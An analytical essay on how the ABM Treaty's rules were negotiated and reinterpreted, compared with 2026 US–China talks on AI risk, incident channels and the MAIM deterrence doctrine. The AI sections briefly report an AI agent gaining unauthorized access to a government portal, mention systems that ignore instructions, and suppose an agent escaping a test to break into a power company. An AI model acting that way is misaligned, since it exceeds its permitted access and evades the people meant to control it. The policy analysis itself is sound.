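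It was harder to stop either side from giving its antiaircraft weapons an ABM role, because an antiaircraft missile that can hit a warhead may look like one that can't. The treaty therefore forbids testing such equipment "in an ABM mode", but it does not define the phrase. In April 1972 the Americans gave examples. They would count a missile as tested this way if it was flown against a target that followed a strategic missile's path, and a radar if it tracked such a target during reentry. They exempted radars used for range safety or measurement. The Soviets later relied on this exemption when the Americans complained about the SA-5 radar.

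The two governments agreed on a definition in November 1978. In further documents dated September 1997 and reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (1997), negotiators stated that they were leaving it unchanged. Officials from both sides worked out such definitions in the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), where they also raised complaints about compliance. The commission normally met at least twice a year. It had no judges, so neither side could make the other accept its view.

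The two governments kept clarifying the rules even when they had very different aims. In June 1985, more than two years after Reagan's SDI speech, they reached an understanding on operating air-defense equipment at the same time as ABM equipment. It applied only while a strategic missile or an ABM interceptor was in flight, and the United States continued to complain about other cases.

The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313* (1988) is good evidence that officials could apply the treaty's text without accepting the doctrine behind it. It told American delegates to a review of the treaty to reject any language suggesting that mutual vulnerability was a workable long-term solution, although it called this the treaty's "conceptual basis". Yet most of the directive is about compliance with particular clauses. It argues, for example, that the Soviets had begun to deploy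 a radar near the city of Gomel by building a base for it. It also reminded delegates of Washington's position that any violation of Article I, the general ban on territorial defense, would also violate a more specific article. On that view, the delegates did not have to agree with the Soviets about the treaty's purpose.

But the specific rules did not settle everything. The Soviets proposed classifying radars by their physical characteristics, but the directive rejected this because those characteristics would not reliably distinguish ABM radars from early-warning radars. Officials also had to consider how a radar worked with the systems around it.

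### Weapons that did not yet exist

In July 1971 the American delegation asked Washington whether the treaty should cover ABM systems, such as lasers, that did not rely on radars and missiles. J. Graham Parsons, the State Department's representative, conceded that laser weapons sounded like "Buck Rogers", the science-fiction hero, but sympathized with Pentagon officials who thought it unwise to restrict new technologies. Smith wanted the treaty to cover every conceivable system.

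Smith (1971), in *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation*, asked Nixon whether the United States wanted lasting stability or "just a temporary truce in ABMs" until better systems arrived. He warned that a truce could lead to a race in futuristic weapons. He also objected to a proposal to let lasers do the work of radars, because it would allow the Soviets to build sensors all over their country while the Americans were demanding tight limits on radars.

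The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed restrictions on future systems, while Packard and the arms-control agency supported them. Kissinger wanted to put off the question because such weapons would not matter until the 1980s. Nixon gave Smith most of what Smith wanted. Nixon told the delegation to seek a ban on deploying ABM systems that used anything other than interceptors, launchers and radars, and a ban on even developing or testing systems based in space, in the air, at sea or on mobile platforms. But he wanted to continue research on fixed, land-based lasers, and he forbade "detailed discussion" of future systems so that the Soviets would not notice the American interest. Avoiding that discussion made it harder to write a clear rule.

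On 30 November 1971 Aleksandr Shchukin accepted the ban on mobile systems but opposed a separate article on future systems, saying that no serious treaty had ever prohibited "something unknown". Ten days later he asked why the treaty should prohibit a new component that did the same job more efficiently and cheaply. He was receptive when Paul Nitze, an American delegate, suggested agreeing in principle that neither side would deploy a new kind of system until both governments had approved it.

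Garthoff worked out the wording with two Soviet officials, Oleg Grinevsky and Nikolai Kishilov. When Grinevsky suggested that Article II describe an ABM system as "consisting of" its parts, Garthoff proposed "currently consisting of", so that the article would also cover new kinds of parts. On 26 January 1972 Grinevsky said the Soviets had accepted the American position on future systems "entirely", except that they wanted it in a joint interpretation instead of the treaty itself. A few days later the Americans agreed that new devices could assist an ABM system if they did not substitute for an interceptor, launcher or radar. The Soviets then asked for the phrase "based on other physical principles", which settled the matter.

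The result was Agreed Statement D. Its stated aim is to ensure that neither side deploys ABM systems except as Article III allows. If systems "based on other physical principles" are "created in the future", the two governments are to discuss specific limits on them and agree on those limits through the treaty's amendment procedure.

### The broad and narrow readings

On 6 October 1985 Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, said on television that the treaty permitted testing and development involving new physical concepts and restricted only deployment. This became known as the *broad* reading because it gave SDI more freedom, and the traditional, stricter reading became known as the *narrow* one.

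On the narrow reading, Article II covers any system meant to stop strategic missiles, and its list of components gives only the examples that existed in 1972. A laser in orbit is therefore an ABM component, and Article V bans developing or testing it. Statement D matters mainly for fixed, land-based lasers, which either side may develop and test but may not deploy without the other's agreement.

Under the broad reading, the treaty defines ABM systems as only the interceptors, launchers and radars listed in Article II. Article V therefore does not apply to a laser. Only Agreed Statement D does, and it restricts only deployment.

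| Device | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor missile in space | No development, testing or deployment | The same |
| Laser weapon in space | No development, testing or deployment | Development and testing allowed; deployment only by agreement |
| Fixed, land-based laser weapon | Development and testing allowed; deployment only by agreement | The same |

The text offers some support for the broad reading. Article III bans every deployment it does not expressly allow, so if lasers were ABM components, Statement D might seem unnecessary. But the statement's opening words refer to an existing obligation not to deploy, which suggests the negotiators thought this obligation already covered new systems. The broad reading also oddly allows a country to test a laser in orbit but not a rocket that does the same job.

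The negotiating record favors the narrow reading, though it isn't conclusive. Reagan's White House directive of 11 October 1985, *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program*, claims that American views on future technology "were not, at the time, shared by our negotiating partner". That fairly describes Shchukin's position in November 1971, but not Grinevsky's in late January 1972. Grinevsky and Kishilov had also agreed earlier that January that Articles I, II and III would ban future systems, although others in their delegation apparently disagreed. If Article II covers lasers, Article V should too, since it uses the same terms. But in the exchanges that Burr summarizes, the two sides talked mostly about deployment, so it is partly an inference that the Soviets agreed to ban testing lasers in space.

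Nitze, whose suggestion had helped to produce Statement D, was by then advising Reagan and Secretary of State George Shultz. The day after McFarlane's appearance, he called the legal question ambiguous in *ABM Treaty Interpretation* but saw little reason to change the official reading. The traditional reading allowed SDI's entire planned five-year, $26 billion program.

He also warned that a literal reading could hurt the United States. Agreed Statement F exempts radars for tracking objects in space from the limit on potential, without qualification. To call the Krasnoyarsk radar a violation, Washington had to read that exemption in light of the treaty's general purpose. If it read Statement D literally, it would have little basis for objecting to a literal Soviet reading of Statement F.

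Smith said the broad reading would gut the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Reykjavik Summit*. Almost all the other American negotiators rejected it too, as did the Soviets and many NATO allies. In his directive, Reagan called the broad reading "fully justified" but kept SDI within the narrow one. In 1987 Congress limited SDI tests to those the narrow reading allowed. Soon after Bill Clinton became president in 1993, the arms-control agency restored that reading as official policy.

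### Why the reading changed

Loose drafting made the dispute possible. Statement D did not mention Article V, and Nixon had discouraged the conversations that might have exposed the problem. But the text was thirteen years old when the government adopted the broad reading. In *Meeting with the National Security Planning Group*, McFarlane (1985) told Reagan that this reading "came to light" while officials were studying the treaty and negotiating record to find the limits on SDI research. The official reading changed again under Clinton, without any change to the text.

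Changed interests are therefore the main cause. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger was open about his own. Nitze (1986), in *NSPG Meeting, 11:00 a.m., October 27, 1986*, records him saying, "Our goal is not the strict observation of the Treaty." He wanted to develop and deploy a defense, and said the United States needed a new treaty that would allow this. In the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting*, he asked Reagan to deploy the first phase of SDI as soon as possible. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence*, which supported the broad reading, called it legally as correct as the narrow one and concluded that the choice between them was a matter of policy.

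Clearer drafting would still have helped, because it would have forced Reagan to choose between obeying the limit and openly leaving the treaty. The resistance from Congress and the allies suggests that leaving would have been politically damaging.

The lack of a common purpose also contributed to the dispute, but mostly within Washington. Nixon had given Smith much of the rule he wanted without settling whether the treaty was a lasting commitment or a truce. By 1985 Moscow was defending the strict limits that the Americans had first proposed. Even if both governments had shared a purpose in 1972, a later president could have rejected it.

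### A dividing line for opposite reasons

The treaty limited defenses against strategic missiles but not against shorter-range ones, and it did not draw a precise line between the two. Washington and Moscow negotiated one in the 1990s. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*, the Americans wanted to keep the treaty from restricting their advanced defenses against shorter-range missiles, known as theater defenses, while the Russians wanted to limit what those defenses could do because they feared the Americans might use them against Russian strategic missiles.

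Clinton and President Boris Yeltsin nonetheless agreed on the main terms in March 1997, according to GovInfo's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1997). In tests of the faster theater systems, neither side would use target missiles that flew faster than 5 kilometers per second or farther than 3,500 kilometers. They also agreed not to develop, test or deploy space-based theater interceptors, or substitutes for them "based on other physical principles". This time the ban on testing explicitly covered new technologies.

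The Arms Control Association's *New START II and ABM Documents* reports that the states represented at the SCC, which by then included three other former Soviet republics, completed the documents that September. Russia ratified the agreement on the dividing line in May 2000, but it never went to the United States Senate for approval and so never took effect. The two governments had agreed on numbers despite their opposite aims, but the agreement did not secure political support in Washington.

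### The American withdrawal

President George W. Bush's administration acknowledged that its missile defense plans would violate the treaty, rather than trying to reinterpret it. The Pentagon wanted to use radars built for other purposes in its tests, and its lawyers admitted that this was inconsistent with Article VI, which barred giving other equipment an ABM role. The Pentagon also planned five interceptor silos at Fort Greely, Alaska, apparently for emergency use as well as testing. The text was clear enough on these points that the administration had to change its plans, amend the treaty or withdraw from it.

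In December 2001 Bush announced that the United States would leave the treaty, which required a departing party to cite "extraordinary events" that had jeopardized its supreme interests. According to the Arms Control Association, he argued that relations with Moscow no longer had to rest on the threat of mutual destruction, and that the treaty prevented defenses against terrorists and "rogue states". His advisers were thinking particularly of Iraq and North Korea. During his campaign Bush had promised to offer Russia amendments first, but his administration never proposed any.

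On 9 May 1972 Smith had named a different reason for leaving, telling the Soviets that the United States would have grounds to withdraw if the two sides did not agree on more complete limits on offensive arms within five years. This warning followed from the idea that limits on defenses should help to restrain offensive weapons. The five years passed without such an agreement, but the United States stayed in the treaty for another quarter of a century.

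Russia had wanted to keep the treaty. Burr wrote in November 2001 that President Vladimir Putin saw it as a source of stability and that Russian officials had shown no interest in withdrawing jointly. When Bush gave notice, Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russian security. In May 2002 the two presidents signed a new treaty reducing strategic warheads. The day after the ABM Treaty lapsed, Russia announced that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 agreement that had never taken effect and would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles. In 2018 Putin presented several new strategic weapons as a response to the American withdrawal.

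McNamara's argument predicts this kind of response, but the evidence for it is mixed. Russia did not begin a rapid buildup in 2002, perhaps because it could not afford one. Its leaders had other reasons to keep MIRVs and develop new missiles, and blaming Washington suited them.

Russia's defense of the treaty is not clear evidence that it held the doctrine either. Savelyev (1992), in *Toward U.S.-Russian Strategic Defense*, reports that the Russian government called the treaty a "bulwark of strategic stability" and supported the narrow reading. But Yeltsin was then also discussing a joint missile defense with the Americans, and a senior Russian diplomat argued that the treaty restricted only national defenses. Savelyev points out that the text has no such exception. Russian officials were more flexible about the limit when they expected to share a defense than nine years later, when the Americans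 planned to build one alone.

The American decision to withdraw in 2001 is some evidence against a lasting shared doctrine, since two governments that had shared one in 1972 and kept it should both have defended the treaty. But a president who accepted McNamara's argument could still have withdrawn, because the argument concerned large defenses against a rival with a large arsenal, and McNamara himself had announced a light defense against China. Such a president would probably have tried first to amend the treaty to allow a small system while keeping the ban on a large one. Bush proposed no amendments, which is stronger evidence than the withdrawal itself against a lasting American commitment to the doctrine.

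The competitive explanation predicts that the side with the better technology will lose interest in the limit and the weaker side will defend it. This fits 2001 well, as well as the reversal since 1967, when Washington was urging limits and Kosygin was defending antimissile systems. But the United States was also ahead in 1972 and signed anyway, so the explanation also has to account for what had held Washington back, such as opposition in Congress and the Soviet Union's ability to respond with more missiles.

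Part of that account is the view that Nixon's White House never held the doctrine. If it is right, we would expect Washington to loosen or leave the treaty once supporters of missile defense had enough political power and a system they trusted. Those supporters gained influence under Reagan but met resistance in Congress, lost the argument under Clinton, and faced much less opposition after the attacks of September 2001. But Bush gave notice of withdrawal before the system was proven, when the Pentagon was still testing its interceptors and had none ready to defend the country.

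## US–China talks on AI limits without an agreed account of the risk

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to discuss the risks of AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence" and Beijing still calls AI, and to open a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments have also endorsed human control of some military decisions. None of this restricts what either side may develop, so the talks have achieved much less than the ABM Treaty did.

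### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. The American envoys complained that China and others were misusing AI, and the Chinese complained about American "restrictions and pressure" (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*). According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing treated the meeting largely as a way to steady the wider relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while Washington saw it as a specialized channel for managing dangerous technology.

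In Lima that November, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included the point in their summaries of the meeting. They gave up little by doing so, since neither had announced any plan to give that decision to a computer, and they did not define human control or arrange for anyone to check it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* called it the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached, and noted that the Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

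Trump and Xi revived the talks in May 2026 by agreeing in Beijing to hold a formal dialogue (South China Morning Post, 2026). During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments published almost identical texts. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese State Council's version, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the American one, contains the same promises but uses "AI" instead of "SI".

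The White House added that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". The difference did no harm because no obligation in the text depended on what either term meant.

The word "incident" may cause more trouble. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) noted that the White House had not defined it. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) added that nobody had explained what each side would have to tell the other. Washington and Moscow were more specific in September 1971, eight months before the ABM Treaty, when they promised to notify each other at once of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war.

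On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent outlined plans for the dialogue, in which the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for preserving human control. He did not say whether the incident channel was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA noted that neither government put this understanding in a written statement after the talks. In the Chinese account, Xi said AI must always remain under human control but did not mention military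 decisions (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The new understanding covers more than the Lima statement but has a weaker basis, because only Washington has described its military part.

Trump also announced "joint guardrails" with Xi on 20 November but gave no details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). In early December the two presidents were about to meet for the fourth time that year. Their armed forces had held two rounds of talks in November on avoiding crises and accidents. But a memorandum on the subject, promised in September, was progressing slowly because American officials disagreed about it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

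Governments can agree on a *channel*, which commits them to communicate; a *principle*, which describes how they should behave but gives neither side a way to check compliance; or a *verifiable limit*, which caps something the other side can observe, as the ABM Treaty did by allowing no more than 100 launchers at a site.

| Measure | Who has stated it | What it requires | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
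| Lima statement, November 2024 | Both governments | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Principle |
| Dialogue, September 2026 | Both governments | Officials exchange views on risks and benefits | Channel |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Both governments | Each side can contact the other about undefined "incidents" | Channel |
| Human involvement in major military actions, November 2026 | Washington; Beijing mentions only "human control" of AI in general | Humans take part in the decision | Principle |
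| "Joint guardrails", November 2026 | Washington | Nothing yet | Promise of a later agreement |

### Doubts about control

Washington or Beijing might accept a real limit on AI for several reasons similar to those used to explain the Soviet signature. One reason the Soviets signed was that their missile defense worked badly. The nearest equivalent is a government's doubt that it can control its own AI systems.

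There are grounds for such doubt. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks largely by itself, gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal. Bessent said before the September summit that the two sides had discussed a formal way to communicate about risks, including uncontrolled agents, according to the Arabic news site Arab48 (2026). Trump said in November that the trouble with super intelligence was that "it may be too super".

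Yet both governments rejected calls to slow down. In September the heads of three leading American AI companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, urged the industry to slow its most advanced work. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reported that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman responded by warning against fear-mongering. Trump dismissed fears that AI could destroy humanity as a "sick conspiracy" to help China. Two months later he promised guardrails, so his position may still be changing. In the terms used earlier for vulnerability, both governments have shown *recognition* of the danger, but neither has shown a *preference* for a mutual limit over a race.

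Doubt about control is also a weaker reason to give up a technology than the failure of the Soviet interceptors was. An interceptor that misses protects nothing, but an AI system that sometimes ignores its instructions may still write good software or find weaknesses in an enemy's networks, so its owner would lose a great deal by stopping. A government in that position is more likely to want better tests or to keep the system away from weapons, roughly as Bessent has described, than to build less.

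A government seriously alarmed about its own AI systems would not need a treaty to act. The Soviet Union halved its planned missile defense of Moscow without asking for anything in return. A government would want an agreement if it also feared the other side's uncontrolled systems, or feared falling behind while it paused.

### Who fears whose lead

The competitive explanation is that Moscow wanted the ABM Treaty because it was behind and expected to stay behind. China is probably behind in AI, especially in chips. Trump claimed a lead of "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and Bessent thinks Chinese chips are "probably many years behind", though both men have reasons to exaggerate.

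China's reliance on foreign hardware is better evidence. The Institute for Progress, an American research group, estimated that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power by renting data centers abroad, and another 7 percent from smuggled chips. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites the estimate. If the estimate is right, nearly two-fifths of that computing power will depend on routes Washington is trying to close. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted the use of advanced chips through rented data centers.

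But Beijing wants Washington to lift its restrictions on China, and has not publicly asked for a cap on American AI. In November a foreign ministry spokesman called the American chip controls "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*. A cap might hold China in second place, as the missile freeze that Moscow rejected in 1964 would have held the Soviet Union.

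Chinese commentators also seem to expect their country to catch up. According to Asia Times (2026), they argue that tighter American controls will only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient. Chinese companies have ordered few of the H200 chips that Washington lets them buy with a license, and Bessent thinks they are trying to build their own instead. If Beijing expects to close the gap, it has less reason to want a limit now than Moscow had in 1972.

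Washington has its own reason to refuse. In September Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that a country in the lead doesn't "open it up" to its rival. In November he went further, telling reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

A leader who believes that victory in AI would be decisive is a difficult partner in any agreement. In the earlier example of North and South, the limit held if North could detect cheating and respond within five years. Suppose South now values each year as the only country with a missile defense at 30 points instead of 9. It still gets 60 points for complying for ten years. If it cheats and North responds after two years, South gets 30 points in each of those years and 3 in each of the other eight, or 84 in total. The limit now holds only if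 North responds within about thirteen months, which would require far closer monitoring.

The United States also needs China's agreement less than it needed Moscow's. Bargaining was its only peaceful way to stop the Soviet Union from building interceptors, but it can restrict China's computing power without Beijing's consent because American companies design many of the chips that China wants. This gives Beijing some reason to suspect that an American proposal for limits would be another attempt to hold China back.

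The United States could also bargain with its chip controls, as it did with Safeguard, by relaxing them in return for limits that China would not otherwise accept. Neither government has announced such an offer, and the Trump administration is divided over the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favored selling chips to China, while Bessent has taken a harder line.

Bessent tries to separate the military understanding from the rivalry, saying that a rule against launching a major operation without human involvement has "nothing to do with competition". He could be right if both armies would keep humans in charge anyway. But Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research group, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. An army that hopes to win this way will see the time a human needs to think as a disadvantage,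 so the rule would affect how well it can compete.

### Cost, terrorists and calmer relations

Soviet witnesses mentioned cost more often than any other material motive, but it doesn't seem to be pushing the United States or China toward limits on AI. A nationwide missile defense would have earned the Soviet Union nothing, whereas both governments expect AI to make their countries richer, so a limit looks expensive to them. In November Trump said he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He also wants companies to keep building data centers in the United States despite opposition from voters in both parties. Beijing's view of the expense is harder to judge, but its chip effort suggests that it will pay a lot to avoid depending on American suppliers. If AI failed to produce the expected profits, both governments might come to want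 a limit without having changed their minds about AI's dangers.

The AI race already resembles what McNamara called an action-reaction phenomenon. Bessent says that Chinese models are dangerous and that the best defense is for American laboratories to stay ahead. McNamara thought such a pattern was a reason to stop, but he was discussing missile interceptors. AI might protect computer networks against attacks by other AI, in which case Bessent's argument is sound. If attackers can always adapt more cheaply than defenders, the argument has the same weakness McNamara saw in missile defense.

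Both governments also fear third parties. A paper from Tsinghua CISS, a security research center in Beijing, warns that small groups or individuals could gain biological capabilities that only advanced state laboratories once had, and argues that neither country would benefit. In the 1960s, worries about third countries were a reason to keep a small missile defense, whereas worries about terrorists and criminals using AI are a reason to control who can copy or use the most capable models. Washington and Beijing could agree on such controls and still develop their own systems as fast as they liked.

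Even so, the two governments describe the threat differently. Bessent blames Chinese models for AI-based attacks. The Chinese foreign ministry calls for "open and inclusive development" of AI. Washington might therefore see a ban on giving everyone access to powerful models as common sense, while Beijing might see it as another American restriction.

The wish for a calmer relationship best explains what the two governments have agreed so far. Xi wants stable ties with Washington before an important party congress in 2027, and a dialogue with no binding limits is an easy way to show progress. Cameron gave a similar motive for the arms agreements of 1972. Both governments use the phrase "strategic stability", though neither usage has much to do with the American theory of stability from the 1960s. In the joint outcomes listed in Xinhua's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's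 visit* (2026), the phrase describes a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, also says he seeks strategic stability, but he insists on a "favorable balance of power" in Asia.

### The case for starting with shared interests

Many people who work on US–China relations think limits can begin with interests alone. One participant in an unofficial dialogue on military AI, which the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run for seven years, said the dialogue takes place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest" (Brookings, *The Beijing Brief*, 2026).

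In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren support this view with the history of earlier talks. They found that the two countries can sustain a dialogue on shared risks when officials meet regularly, keep to a narrow subject and each see some practical or strategic value in it. Their main model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. Its working group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, the same week that Washington tightened its chip controls. The officers could discuss how to avoid a collision in the South China Sea without agreeing on who owned it.

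Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas gave the idea a theoretical basis in a 2021 article, *Bridging the gap*. They applied Sunstein's concept of an incompletely theorized agreement to two groups of AI scholars, one concerned mostly with present harms and the other with the long-term effects of much more powerful systems. These groups often seemed to think they were competing for attention. Stix and Maas proposed that they work together on particular policies both had reason to want, without settling which risks mattered more.

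Stix and Maas make a good case that the US and China can choose a common measure for different reasons, but they don't show that either could safely rely on it. Their argument applies only partly to governments, because a government may lose a military advantage if the other secretly breaks an AI limit, while a group of scholars loses an ally if the other stops supporting a joint policy.

American and Chinese officials could support the understanding on human involvement in military decisions for different reasons. An American officer might fear that software will start a war by mistake, while a Chinese official might not want machines to weaken the Communist Party's command of the army. Neither has to accept the other's reason, but they do need to agree on what "involvement" means.

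### What the two sides would have to count

The main argument for agreeing on shared concepts first is that AI has no obvious equivalent of launchers and radars. The ABM Treaty's negotiators could regulate equipment that satellites could see. Their least successful rule covered weapons that did not yet exist, and most of an AI agreement might resemble that rule.

The Shenzhen understanding already has this problem. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether a commander could satisfy it by approving a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike. Suppose software selects 1,000 targets during a ten-hour attack. If approving the operation is enough, one officer does so at the start and has no further role. If he must confirm every strike, he has 36 seconds for each target and would probably accept nearly everything the software recommended,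 which is the danger Liao described. The other country could not tell from the attack whether he had approved it once, hurriedly approved 1,000 strikes or approved nothing at all.

Definitions also matter for the incident channel. If an American AI agent escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese power company, American officials might call it an accident and hesitate to report it while still investigating. Chinese officials, who could see only the intrusion, might call it an attack. The Tsinghua CISS paper warns of this kind of misreading. The two sides will save time when they use the channel if they have already agreed on which events to report and how soon.

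Two governments can settle these disputes about definitions without a shared doctrine. But in AI, the choice of what to limit depends much more on what each government thinks the danger is.

| The main danger | What a government would want to limit | What the other side could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists or criminals use capable models | Public release of models and access to them | Public releases, but not secret copying |
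| Systems escape human control | Use of models that have failed safety tests | Test results, if companies share them |
| The rival gains a decisive lead | Computing power for training | Some chips and large data centers |
| Software speeds up a military crisis | AI in command systems | Very little |

In 1972, a Soviet planner worried about money and an American official worried about first strikes could both count interceptors. With AI, an American who fears terrorists and a Chinese official who fears American dominance would choose different things to count, which is the best reason to discuss the risks before negotiating a limit.

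Several proposals begin with reaching a common account of the risk. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* endorses a suggestion by Christina Knight and Scott Singer that the two governments build "a shared understanding of risk" and exchange methods for reducing it. It proposes starting with technical problems such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and faulty code that could damage critical infrastructure. Another paper from Tsinghua CISS suggests using three categories from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review: misuse by non-state actors, malfunction, and wider effects on society. It recommends beginning with misuse.

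Computing power is the most promising thing to count. Training a large model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and the chips and power supplies needed are hard to hide. Suppose, with invented but realistic numbers, that the two governments banned training runs of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A data center has 100,000 chips, and each can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second but manages 40 percent of that in practice. Together they perform 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second, so inspectors would have about 29 days to notice the run before it reached the limit.

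The same chips can be used to train a banned model or to answer harmless questions, so inspectors would have to know what the computers were doing as well as where they were. A company could also spread the work over ten smaller centers, each doing only a tenth of the banned amount of computation. Some of those centers might be in other countries, where China already rents much of its computing power, so the two governments could not arrange inspections by themselves.

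A limit on training compute would also go out of date. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result each year, after three years a training run at the limit would produce a model that would originally have needed eight times as much computing power. The limit would need frequent revision, and officials who disagreed about the danger would have trouble agreeing on each new number.

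The two governments have not begun to deal with these problems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither has explained how anyone would monitor the Shenzhen understanding. American companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House are to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and adopt minimum internal controls by the end of January 2027, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*. Those audits might produce evidence useful for an international agreement, but Beijing has no right to see them.

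Discussions of risk can also replace limits. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, has said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". A government with that view could spend years comparing categories of risk without offering any restraint. The SALT negotiators worked out their definitions while bargaining over sites and numbers, rather than waiting for shared concepts.

The safest course is probably to combine work on shared definitions with practical cooperation on one small subject. A Tsinghua scholar quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and would concentrate on areas where the two countries' interests overlap, though her examples include talks on terminology as well as joint exercises and incident reporting. If officials rehearsed the case of the escaped agent together, they would soon find out which words they needed to define.

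### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In 2025, three Americans tried to supply the missing doctrine in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They were Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They called the doctrine *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction.

Hendrycks and his coauthors argued from the premise that a country far ahead in AI might dominate its rivals or lose control of its own systems, either of which would endanger everyone else. Rivals who saw a country bidding for dominance would therefore sabotage its project, first by covert cyberattack and, if that failed, perhaps by bombing its data centers. Since AI projects are vulnerable to such attacks, each country would expect its own bid to fail and would hold back. They thought this already described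 the situation of the major powers, but wanted governments to make it more stable through clearer warnings and better communication.

The doctrine appeals to anyone who wants limits. It gives a government that mistrusts its rival a selfish reason to accept inspection, because a country is less likely to be sabotaged if it can show that it isn't seeking dominance. It also makes the fear of a rival's victory and the fear of a runaway AI system reasons for the same restraint.

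Critics soon questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons. In a RAND commentary, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argued that threats of sabotage could make a crisis more dangerous. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, and both sides can usually tell whether one has happened. Under MAIM, a government has to strike first, in peacetime, based on what it thinks its rival is about to achieve.

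Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, objected that governments may be unable to see when a rival is getting close. An example with invented numbers shows how serious this could be. Suppose a country watches 50 large AI projects abroad. Two are real bids for dominance and the rest are harmless. Its intelligence service flags 80 percent of the real bids as dangerous, but also 10 percent of the harmless projects. On average, it would flag 1.6 of the two real bids and 4.8 of the 48 harmless projects. If the government sabotaged every flagged project, three out of four attacks would hit a harmless one.

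Supporters can reply that the threat doesn't have to be precise to work. Nuclear powers never knew exactly what would provoke each other either, and that uncertainty made them careful. This reply is fair for a government deciding whether to take a risk, but less so for one that might be attacked over a project it considers ordinary.

Under MAIM, governments would also have to stay vulnerable, as they did under the ABM Treaty. A country that protected its data centers well enough could pursue dominance without fear of sabotage, so good protection would have the same effect as a good missile defense. But companies need strong security to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing their models, and Hendrycks and his coauthors recommended it. Some of the same measures would keep out a foreign saboteur. Negotiators could count interceptors, but they would find it very hard to agree on how well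 a company may protect its computers.

Neither government mentioned MAIM in the agreements of September and November 2026. Trump seems to share its premise, since he believes that whoever wins in AI wins overall, but he concludes that the United States should stay ahead. Wang, who now leads AI work at Meta, wrote in November that it was "hard to imagine" humans controlling systems a thousand times smarter than themselves. He asked researchers to change course, whereas MAIM relies on rival governments to stop them.

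A doctrine that only one government accepted could be worse than no doctrine. If Chinese leaders came to believe in MAIM and American leaders did not, Beijing might see Trump's promise to keep a decisive lead as a bid for dominance that calls for sabotage under MAIM. Washington would probably treat that sabotage as an act of war. An agreed list of reportable incidents would do more to prevent this than a doctrine only one side accepted.
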